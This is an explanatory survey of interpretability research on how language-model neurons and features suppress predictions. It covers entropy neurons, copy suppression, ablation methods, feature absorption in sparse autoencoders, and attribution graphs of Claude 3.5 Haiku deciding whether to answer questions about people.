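In most of the gated neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly at right angles. Even so, Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons in which both vectors seem to detect the same concept. They call this double checking. It is possible because two vectors at right angles can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1).

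Double checking makes detection more precise. If w_gate and w_in were both (1, 0), the neuron would have an open gate and a positive activation in half of the plane. If w_gate is (1, 0) and w_in is (0, 1), this happens only in the quarter where both readings are positive. The paper suggests that this is why conditional neurons are much more common than unconditional ones.

Two checks can also disagree. Suppose (1, 1) stands for "city", w_gate is (1, 0) and w_in is (0, 1):

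| Stream | Gate reading | w_in reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | City | City | 3.5 |
| (2, −2) | City | Not a city | −3.5 |
| (−2, 2) | Not a city | City | −0.5 |
| (−2, −2) | Not a city | Not a city | 0.5 |

When the gate indicates a city and w_in doesn't, the neuron activates as strongly as when both do, but with the opposite sign, so it subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. It responds only weakly in the reverse case, when w_in indicates a city and the gate doesn't.

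Neuron 25.8607 in OLMo-7B may work this way. All three of its weight vectors relate to cities, and the opposite of w_out relates to places that are not cities, such as villages and national governments. The neuron activates on "Paris". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that when the gate responds but w_in doesn't detect that the text is about a city, the neuron promotes another reading, such as "Paris" as a name for the French government. If so, "you might expect a city, but actually not" would describe those cases well. This also matches the gated "bank" neuron from the first section, whose activations had opposite signs in river texts and money texts.

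The evidence for this is thin. The researchers describe most of these extra case studies as quick analyses of weights, and they don't report whether the neuron's activation on "Paris" is positive or negative in different contexts. This would be easy to check with minimal pairs, by recording the activation at "Paris" after a sentence about tourism and after one about a diplomatic dispute. If the interpretation is right, the activation should be positive after the first sentence and negative after the second.

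### Suppression that the cosine misses

Neuron 25.8607 is a proportional change neuron, so a search limited to the depletion classes would miss it. Gerstner and Schütze also sorted OLMo-7B's neurons by their effect on the next token, using Gurnee and colleagues' categories. Of the 410 suppression neurons, 206 were proportional change neurons, 203 were orthogonal output neurons and only one belonged to a depletion class.

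That split is partly uncertain because a gated neuron can raise or lower the same tokens depending on its sign. The researchers guessed the usual sign from the cosine between w_gate and w_in, and they warn that this guess is not very reliable. Their rule classes the "again" neuron as a prediction neuron, although it lowers "again" at most tokens. Some other depletion neurons may also suppress their tokens more often than the rule implies. Even so, the 203 orthogonal output neurons show that a neuron can lower a set of tokens without writing to a direction it reads.

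Comparing a neuron's input and output weights by cosine can fail to show that both involve the same word. Both input vectors of neuron 29.4101 respond to "YouTube", and its output strongly suppresses that word while promoting others such as "views", "channels" and forms of "subscribe". Judged by these words, the neuron replaces what it detects with likely continuations, but its cosines make it an orthogonal output neuron. Gerstner and Schütze warn that similar weights don't necessarily mean similar concepts, and that orthogonal vectors can represent nearly the same concept.

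A contradiction neuron could even have a clearly positive cosine. Take a simplified, ungated version of the invented "bank" neuron, with one direction for the word "bank" and one for finance. Its input weights are (4, −3), so the word raises the activation and evidence of finance lowers it. Its output weights are (0, −1), so it subtracts finance when it fires. The cosine is

(4 × 0 + (−3) × (−1)) / (5 × 1) = 0.6

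With a threshold of 0.5, this is an enrichment neuron. It responds when the financial sense is weak and then weakens it further. Yet it does what the contradiction explanation requires, because it fires on "bank" when the context doesn't support the financial sense and removes what remains of that sense. A researcher who searched only for negative cosines would miss it.

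## What changes when such neurons are switched off or altered

A neuron's weights show what it adds to the residual stream when it fires. But later layers may not use what it adds, or other neurons may add the same thing. To find out whether a model depends on a neuron, researchers alter its activation while the model is running and see how the output changes.

### Ablation and patching

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a sample of text. Activation patching runs the model on two texts and copies an activation from one run into the other, as Huang and colleagues did when they swapped activations between sentences about different years.

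The invented "bank" neuron shows how the choice matters. In the corpus of 600 money texts, 300 neutral texts and 100 river texts, its average activation at "bank" is 0.9. Each unit of activation removes one of the word's 3 units of financial meaning.

| Text | Normal activation | Finance left normally | After zero ablation | After mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Neutral | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
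| River | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.1 |

Zero ablation has no effect in the money text, where the neuron was already inactive. Mean ablation weakens the financial meaning there, because it gives the neuron an activation it never has in such texts. Patching the river activation into the money text would remove the financial meaning completely.

Researchers often measure the overall effect of switching off, or ablating, a neuron as a change in perplexity. A model's loss at a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. If perplexity goes up after an ablation, the neuron was helping the model predict the text.

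Averaging the loss over a whole corpus can hide the effect of ablating a neuron that matters in only a few places. Suppose "bank" means a river bank 100 times in a million tokens, and ablating the neuron raises the loss by 1 only on the token after each use. The average loss rises by 0.0001, and perplexity by 0.01%.

### Why a readable signal may have no effect

Researchers can often read a property of the text from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such information may be left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from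 the activations at those positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relied on with the features the model's output was sensitive to. Ablating features that belonged to both groups flipped the output much more often than ablating the same number that only the probe used.

A small effect can also mean that the information survives somewhere else. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ablated the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case. When Jiang removed the information more thoroughly, most of the model's performance on the task turned out to depend on representations that had seemed unimportant. So if ablating a neuron changes almost nothing, the model can work without that neuron but may still depend on the information.

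### A neuron that marks difficult tokens

The firing of neuron 2123 (N2123), in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, is very easy to interpret. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) compared it with seven neurons in the same layer that fire on most tokens. N2123 fired on 0.5% of tokens where all seven fired and on 94.7% of tokens where none did. Balogh tested 1,000 random sets of neurons with roughly similar firing rates, and none showed as large a difference.

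Balogh's later paper, *Darkness Visible*, describes N2123 as a neuron that responds to word fragments and is inhibited by complete content words. This is input-side suppression, but it depends on whether a word is complete, not on whether its usual meaning applies. The description is also uncertain, because the earlier paper lists the neuron's most common tokens as function words and punctuation, such as "a", "the" and commas.

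The two papers also disagree about how often the neuron fires. *Darkness Visible* reports an activation above 1 on 11.3% of tokens and an absolute value above 0.1 on 70.9%. The earlier paper reports 6.2% and 11.3% for the same cutoffs, on a similar amount of text from the same source. *Darkness Visible* ignores the sign, so GELU inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25 also count as firing at the lower cutoff. That could explain some of the difference at 0.1, but none of the difference at 1.

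Zeroing N2123 changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh found an equally small change among the tokens where none of the seven neurons fired, and N2123 is active at nearly all of those, so the small effect doesn't come from averaging over tokens where N2123 is inactive. Forcing it on where all seven fired made no measurable difference. Removing the whole layer raised perplexity by 43.3% where none of the seven fired and by 10.1% where all of them did. N2123 therefore indicates where the layer matters most but has almost no effect of its own. Balogh compares it to a display that counts votes, which can be removed without changing the election.

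Jiang's caution applies here because four other neurons fire on nearly the same tokens as N2123. *Darkness Visible* calls these five neurons the core and describes two other groups that are active alongside them.

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Share of the layer's output size when N2123 is strongly active | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, including N2123 | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Neurons that suppress wrong candidates | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
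| Neurons that mark paragraph and clause boundaries | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three groups | 20 | 81% | +2.1% |

The small figure for the core averages a 2.4% rise where few of the seven neurons fired and a 0.4% fall where most of them did. So the core has a modest effect in difficult places, which zeroing N2123 alone did not reveal. The three groups' separate effects add up to 1.2%, compared with 2.1% for all 20 neurons together, which suggests that the groups partly compensate for one another.

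The ten suppressing neurons matter most, despite their smaller output, but the perplexity figure doesn't show which words they suppress or in what contexts. In the paper's main example, the prompt is "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", and the stream already favored "moon" before the last MLP layer. Adding the core's output moved the prediction towards "the", then adding the suppressing neurons lowered wrong candidates, and adding the layer's other neurons brought back "moon". Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. However, the sequence comes from adding the groups one at a time, whereas all the neurons act at once in the model. "Moon" is also the expected word here, so the example shows output-side suppression without a violated expectation.

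### Where the last layer helps and where it harms

*Darkness Visible* also measured how the whole layer changes the probability of the correct next token, over 204,800 tokens. On average, the layer raised that probability by 0.187 where none of the seven neurons fired and by 0.014 where four fired. It lowered the probability by 0.004 where five fired and by 0.020 where all seven did. The change from benefit to harm between four and five was statistically clear, and five or more neurons fired on about 89% of the tokens.

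Yet in the earlier paper, removing the layer made perplexity 10.1% worse even where all seven neurons fired. Both results can hold because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the layer lowers the probability of one correct token from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises that of another from 0.001 to 0.01. The average probability falls by about 0.02, but the loss rises by only 0.06 on the first token and falls by 2.3 on the second, so perplexity improves a lot. A layer that slightly weakens good predictions but makes bad mistakes less severe would therefore produce both results, and whether it "harms" the prediction depends on the measure.

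### A test with misleading sentences

If N2123 signaled that an expectation had failed, it should respond when a sentence turns out to have a different structure than it first seemed to. *Darkness Visible* tested this with 15 pairs of sentences. In one pair, the misleading sentence is "After the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle", and the other sentence replaces "scratched" with "struggled".

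One sentence at first reads as if the dog scratched the vet, until "took" shows that "the vet" begins a new clause. The other uses "struggled", which can't take an object, so it should be less misleading, at least for a model that uses this fact. There was no detectable difference in N2123's average activation at the word that settles the structure, which was 0.102 in one version and 0.105 in the other.

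This would be good evidence against a contradiction explanation if the model's surprisal had been clearly higher for the misleading sentences. The paper reports that it was higher in 10 of the 15 pairs, with a median difference of 3.1 bits. But the values it lists for the individual pairs give 8 of 15 and a median of 0.3 bits. If the sentences didn't reliably mislead GPT-2, N2123 had little to respond to. The test could also detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

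All these results come from one author's work on one small model, using encyclopedia text. Balogh didn't find the same pattern in layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium or Large, but layer 11 is not the last layer in those models. The later paper's prediction that the pattern will appear in their last layers is still untested.

### Neurons that oppose the correct verb

Perplexity covers every kind of text at once. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) instead studied a single choice, between singular and plural verbs, in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used minimal pairs such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". Their measure was the agreement gap:

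gap = ln(probability of the correct verb / probability of the wrong verb)

The researchers mean-ablated groups of components to measure how much of the gap disappeared, and swapped the components' activations between the two sentences of a pair to measure how far the model's preference shifted towards the other verb. A circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head accounted for 78% of the gap in the first test and 83% of the shift in the second. Ten of the neurons detect plural subjects, the head carries that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb there.

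Three of those eight favor the correct verb, and the other five oppose it. Four of the five fire after plural subjects and push against plural verbs, while the fifth fires after singular subjects and pushes against singular verbs. Ablating any one of the five widened the gap between the correct and wrong verbs by 2.7–7.0%, and ablating all five widened it by 24.7%. The normal gap was 3.48, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Without the five neurons, it would be about 77 times as likely. If these two verbs were the only options, the correct verb's probability would rise from about 97% to 98.7%.

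These neurons lower a prediction that the text has made likely, so they show output-side suppression. But nothing in "The keys to the cabinet" counts against "are", so a description such as "you might expect this, but actually not" would roughly capture the effect but give the wrong reason for it.

### How opposing the right answer can reduce the loss

The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small also contains neurons that make correct answers less likely. For 20 factual prompts, *Darkness Visible* zeroed the 20 neurons in that layer that an attribution method ranked as most responsible for the answer. The correct answer became *more* likely for 17 of the prompts, and its probability rose by an average of 8 percentage points across all 20 prompts. Many of these neurons belong to the groups described above, whose removal makes the model worse on ordinary text.

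The way language models learn offers one explanation. Suppose a model's first guess is right 95% of the time across many similar choices. If it gives that guess a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 0.240. If neurons that oppose the guess lower the probability to 0.95, the average loss falls to 0.199. These neurons are worth keeping because they raise the loss only from 0.01 to 0.05 when the guess is right, but lower it from 4.6 to 3.0 when the guess is wrong.

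A test in which the expected answer is always correct will therefore make such neurons look useless. This may be why the anti-agreement neurons look useless. At the end of training, the Pythia model got both sentences right in 94.8% of pairs, and its errors came when the noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet". Some uncertainty about the verb is reasonable for a model that makes such mistakes. Yao and colleagues did not test whether the anti-agreement neurons help in these cases or on other text, so the neurons could equally be side effects of some unrelated function.

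### Neurons that lower confidence in every prediction

This suggests that suppression regulates how confident the model is, which is a rival to the contradiction explanation. The best evidence comes from entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, so higher entropy means less confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons raise or lower entropy.

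After the last layer, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. It then takes the dot product of the result with each token's vector to get that token's score, and turns the scores into probabilities. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to a few directions in which the token vectors have very small components. Their output therefore has little direct effect on any score, but it makes the stream larger, so the division shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the stream doubles in size, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%.

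To test this, the researchers ablated six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, first normally and then with the division held fixed. Holding it fixed removed much, and in some cases most, of the neurons' effect on the loss, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

One of the six is N2123, and four of the others also appear in *Darkness Visible*, two in the core and two among the ten suppressing neurons. *Darkness Visible* doesn't cite this earlier work and interprets the neurons differently, describing the core as pushing predictions towards function words such as "the" and "in". If three of the five core neurons write mostly in directions that the token vectors don't use, the words that best match their output may be a poor guide to what they do. This would also help explain how the core can produce 54%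 of the layer's output and hardly affect perplexity.

The two papers also measured different things. Perplexity reflects the net change in loss, so increases and decreases cancel. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss at each token. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.02 at half of all tokens and lowers it by 0.02 at the rest, perplexity stays the same although every prediction has changed. The result for N2123 is therefore compatible with a small role in regulating confidence.

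Another of the six, N2378, has a much clearer effect. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens followed by a copy of it, which makes the model very confident during the repetition. When they kept N2378 from rising above its average activation in the first passage, entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads, which detect and continue repeated text, returned the neuron's activation almost to its earlier level. So the neuron responds to repetition and makes the model less sure that the repetition will continue. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented much larger losses on confident mistakes.

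Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. One such neuron in a Pythia model lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of words, because the model otherwise predicts common words too often. A neuron that lowers the score of "the" may therefore be correcting this general bias, even when nothing in the text makes "the" less likely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), summarizing later work on individual neurons, describes the neurons involved in token frequency as coordinated but scattered through the model.

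Later studies support much of this account of entropy neurons but show its limits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium and found that entropy changed far more than loss. Versions of the model without the final rescaling were overconfident, but disabling these neurons could not fully explain the overconfidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, so these neurons don't explain why the two models differ in confidence.

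*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested models on prompts that contradicted what they had learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons was more likely than ablating random neurons to change whether a model answered from the prompt or from stored knowledge. These neurons can therefore influence which answer a model gives as well as its confidence.

Ablating the invented "bank" neuron in a river text should have different effects depending on whether the neuron regulates confidence or signals a contradiction. If it only lowers confidence, the ablation should make the model more confident in its predictions without changing their order. If it signals that "bank" doesn't have its financial meaning, the ablation should make words such as "loan" and "teller" more likely relative to words such as "shore".

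### Suppressing a word the model is about to copy

Suppression can also regulate confidence by targeting one word. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found this in an attention head of GPT-2 Small, L10H7. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
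3. It lowers the word's score, which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

The head's weights are consistent with copy suppression. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose scores the head lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. The head also increased entropy and reduced overconfidence more than any other head.

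L10H7 fits "you might expect this, but actually not" better than N2123 does, because it makes the word the model was about to predict less likely. But it responds only to the word being predicted and having appeared before. The head worsened predictions at almost as many tokens as it improved them, so its suppression is often mistaken. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises a similar doubt about heads that seem to suppress false statements in a prompt. If these heads actually suppress copying in general, they should also suppress true statements in the prompt.

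McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads might form to reduce overconfidence, correct excessive copying, or prevent a side effect of using the same vectors to read and predict tokens. The third reason can't be the whole explanation, because copy suppression also occurs, though more weakly, in Pythia, which uses separate vectors.

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) provide some evidence for the second reason. They gave Pythia models unfinished sentences with two names, one of them repeated. For example, if Mary and John visit a store and John then hands a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, the smallest model they tested usually chose the repeated name. It was correct only 32% of the time, well below chance, even as its general predictions improved. Heads that copied the repeated name were already active, but the head that later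 suppresses it gave less than 1% of its attention to the repetition. Copying that head's final weights into the early models produced 35–68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

The order of events fits a correction for excessive copying, though it doesn't rule out a benefit for confidence in general. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy suppression in small models trained to sort lists, in a head that works in parallel with the copying head. The suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output, so it can't be responding to a particular mistake. It seems to adjust how strongly the model copies.

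Copy suppression also makes ablation harder to interpret. When McDougall and colleagues disabled the three heads that copy the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, later heads partly compensated. About 39% of this compensation came from L10H7 and another suppressing head, both of which had less to suppress once the copying stopped. Ablating L10H7 often leads the second head to suppress more. The effect of ablating a neuron can look small in the same way, because a component that normally opposes the neuron becomes less active or a similar one compensates for its loss.

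### Overriding "a" by promoting "an"

A model can also override an expectation without suppressing it. English uses "a" much more often than "an", so "a" is a sensible default. Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large adds a vector that strongly favors "an". In a text about picking apples, earlier layers moved the model towards "a", and the prediction switched to "an" at layer 31. Researchers then replaced "apple" with "lemon", which made the model predict "a". Patching in the neuron's activation from the apple text restored half of the difference between the scores of "an" and "a". Across 10 million tokens of varied text, the more strongly the neuron fired, the more often "an" was the top prediction.

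Measuring only the difference between the scores for "a" and "an" can't show whether a change promoted one or suppressed the other. Suppose the model scores "a" at 2, and "an" and "the" at 0. Raising "an" by 3 and lowering "a" by 3 both put "an" ahead of "a" by 1, but raising "an" makes "the" less likely, while lowering "a" makes it more likely.

| | "a" | "an" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 79% | 11% | 11% |
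| "An" raised by 3 | 26% | 71% | 4% |
| "A" lowered by 3 | 16% | 42% | 42% |

A test for suppression should include a third option, such as "the". With only "a" and "an" to compare, the probability of "a" falls whether a neuron promotes "an" or suppresses "a", so the "an" neuron could be mistaken for one that suppresses "a".

Newer models seem to override "a" in a similar way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoder features instead of neurons. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model already had active features for "accountant". These supported "an" largely through other features that promote "an". The two smallest models always predicted "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably predicted "an".

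Ablating the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely where it was correct, but had almost no effect where "a" was correct. Multiplying the features' activations by five helped models that had wrongly predicted "a". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these features matter most when the correct word differs from the model's default. The features appear simply to represent the coming noun, and they also fire in texts that involve no planning.

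## How suppression works across many neurons and features

A single neuron may be too small a unit to describe, because neurons often work in groups and can compensate for one another. It may also be too large, because one neuron can take part in several unrelated computations. Either way, if a neuron doesn't fire on "bank" in a text about money, that might reveal little about how the model handles the word.

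### Why unrelated concepts can silence a neuron

Superposition can produce suppression unrelated to meaning. A model represents far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap, and a neuron that responds to one concept also responds slightly to many others.

Suppose a stream with two dimensions has to hold three concepts, "bank", money and violins, and their directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. A neuron reads only the "bank" direction, with a strength of 4. The word "bank" supplies one unit of that direction and adds 4 to the neuron's input. A text about money supplies 1.5 units of the money direction, which adds 4 × 1.5 × (−0.5) = −3. These are the same numbers as for the invented neuron in the first section, so with a bias of −2 this neuron is also silent in the money text. A text that supplied 1.5 units of the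 violin direction would also lower the input by 3, so the neuron has no special connection to money.

In a real model with thousands of dimensions, most overlaps are much smaller, though many small ones can add up. Researchers could test whether overlaps cause the suppression by adding unrelated topics to their controlled texts. If text about violins lowers the neuron's input at "bank" as much as text about money does, the main evidence for the contradiction explanation no longer supports it.

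Many researchers deal with superposition by studying features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector from inside the model and computes

feature activations = ReLU(encoder weights × vector + biases)

The autoencoder then approximates the vector by adding up one fixed output vector per feature, each scaled by that feature's activation. Training penalizes both the approximation error and the total activation, so only a few features are active at any token. Because an autoencoder usually has many more features than the stream has dimensions, concepts that share neurons can have separate features. But like a neuron, a feature has an input vector, an output vector and an activation, so it can show the same kinds of suppression.

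### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons mix too many concepts to be useful units, it should take a lot of them to account for even a simple behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that it doesn't. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the most important units and tested them on 40 other pairs. They measured the model's preference as the correct verb's score minus the wrong verb's. They then mean-ablated everything outside the chosen circuit and calculated

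faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no units) / (normal preference − preference with no units)

where "no units" means that every unit has its average activation. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's normal preference.

Two changes to the usual method greatly improved the results for neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the output vector of each MLP layer, in which every entry mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. The first change was to use the neurons' activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to estimate importance with RelP, which treats the attention weights and some other nonlinear steps as constants for a given text, so a single backward pass can estimate every neuron's effect. With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons (counting one neuron at two token positions as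 two) was almost perfectly faithful, as good as a circuit of the same size made of autoencoder features. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

Arora and colleagues also found a single neuron with a large effect. They asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where changing a single neuron had the predicted effect on the answer.

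These results show that a behavior can depend on a small number of neurons, but each could still serve many other behaviors. The automatic description of neuron 725 in layer 19, which is in the verb circuit, mentions chemical production for its positive activations and French verb forms such as "pourra" and "va" for its negative ones. Only the verb forms are relevant to agreement, so either the neuron mixes concepts or the description is poor. For the Dallas question, the method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions.

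Whether this method can find a suppressed neuron depends on the comparison text. With paired texts, a neuron's importance is

(activation in this text − activation in the other text) × effect of one unit of activation

Suppose each unit of activation in the invented "bank" neuron lowers the score of "loan" relative to "shore" by 0.5. The neuron's activation is 0 in the money text and 3 in the river text, so its importance in the money text is (0 − 3) × (−0.5) = 1.5, meaning that its inactivity helps "loan". Without a paired text, the method compares the activation with zero, which gives an importance of 0 × (−0.5) = 0. Arora and colleagues used the unpaired version for the questions about capitals, so any neuron that mattered because it was inactive would be missing from those circuits.

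### How a familiar name overrides a default

The best-documented case of suppression in a larger model involves features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features raise or lower one another and the output.

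When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The graphs suggest that the difference arises in four steps:

1. Features that fire on any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
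3. If the model has learned about the person, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These inhibit the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, which leaves the features that promote a sport to determine the answer.

The researchers tested this by changing the features' activations in the original model.

| Question | Normal response | Change | Result |
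|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word that suggests uncertainty, such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
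| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Strongly inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" features | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy case shows how this suppression can go wrong. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his name weakly activated several "known" features, even though the model apparently couldn't recall one of his papers. Those features inhibited the default, so the model guessed.

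Most of the results fit the proposed circuit, but the third row of the table does not. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activations, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the mechanism. More generally, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The "unknown name" features resemble the invented "bank" neuron with its bias of −2. They fire on names by default but not when other evidence shows that the name is familiar, just as the neuron fires on "bank" unless the context confirms the financial sense. The circuit also shows that input-side and output-side suppression can describe the same event. When the "known answer" features fire, they lower the activation of the "can't answer" features. This is output-side suppression for the "known answer"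 features and input-side suppression for the "can't answer" features.

Unlike in the "bank" example, the evidence that silences the "unknown name" features comes from what the model has stored about a person. Replacing "Batkin" with "Jordan" therefore changes the word as well as the evidence, while in the "bank" example only the surrounding text changes. The default also comes from the format of the conversation, not from the usual meaning of a word. Because the researchers worked with groups of transcoder features that they had sorted by hand, we don't know whether any single neuron behaves this way.

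Inhibition in these graphs doesn't always override a default. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late-layer features that fire just before a word such as "Austin" and make it less likely, and they suspect that these features regulate confidence.

### When a more specific feature takes over

Gaps in a feature itself can also look like suppression by context. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) looked in autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B for features that detect a word's first letter. Feature 6510 in one autoencoder seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe could identify its first letter from the same activations.

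Feature 1085 fired instead of feature 6510, the general "starts with S" feature. Feature 1085 responds to variants of "short", and its output vector points slightly towards "starts with S". This S component is only about a fifth as strong as feature 6510's, but feature 1085 was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the S direction from its output and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has taken over part of the general feature's function.

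The penalty on total activation explains why a general "starts with S" feature can fail to fire on "short". Suppose "short" contains one unit of a "starts with S" direction and one unit of a "short" direction, at right angles to each other, and every feature's output vector has length 1. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature whose output points halfway between the two directions needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, to produce the same vector. The autoencoder can therefore lower its penalty without losing accuracy by using the single feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short".

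Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a small artificial example with four known features. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a more common feature, the autoencoder learned a general feature that fired on the common feature except where the rarer one was also present. Absorption also occurred in every autoencoder they tested on real language models, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely silent and one other feature is clearly responsible.

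The general feature stays inactive on "short" only if its input weights subtract "short" from "starts with S". With weights of +1 on "starts with S" and −1 on "short", the word "sand" gives 1 and "short" gives 0. "Short" inhibits the general feature because another feature already covers that word, even though it starts with S.

Absorption could produce the same activations as contradiction. A general "bank" feature might not fire in texts about money because a more specific "bank account" feature fires there and also supplies the "bank" direction. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could look for a feature that fires exactly where the first does not, then ablate it and see whether the model loses information about the word. The researcher could also examine the first feature's output, since an absorbed "bank" feature should add the word's general meaning when it fires, while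 a contradiction feature should weaken its financial meaning.

This explanation applies more directly to features than to neurons. Ordinary language models are trained without a penalty on total activation, so the cause that Chanin and colleagues identified is missing there. Neurons might still divide up a word's uses for other reasons, but Chanin and colleagues did not test this.

### Which negative weights mean "not"

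Absorption shows that a negative weight can inhibit a unit without contradicting what the unit represents. Other negative weights may have no function. The effect of one unit on another is roughly the dot product of the first unit's output vector and the second's input vector, and superposition makes many of these products nonzero by accident. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say that avoiding such accidental connections was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time.

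Turner, Wu and Batson, at Anthropic, then looked for them in a trained model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and a stream of only 256 dimensions. The researchers replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights. They measured two properties of these weights:

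- **Effectiveness** is how much removing the weight would change the model's predictions, whether for better or worse.
- **Helpfulness** is how much removing the weight would raise the average loss. It is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse.

An interference weight is one that is either ineffective or harmful. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, the researchers estimated effectiveness as

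½ × w² × average of s² × p × (1 − p)

where s is the activation of the unit the weight starts from and p is the probability of the output token. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105. The smaller weight matters about 130 times as much, because it affects a token that might actually come next.

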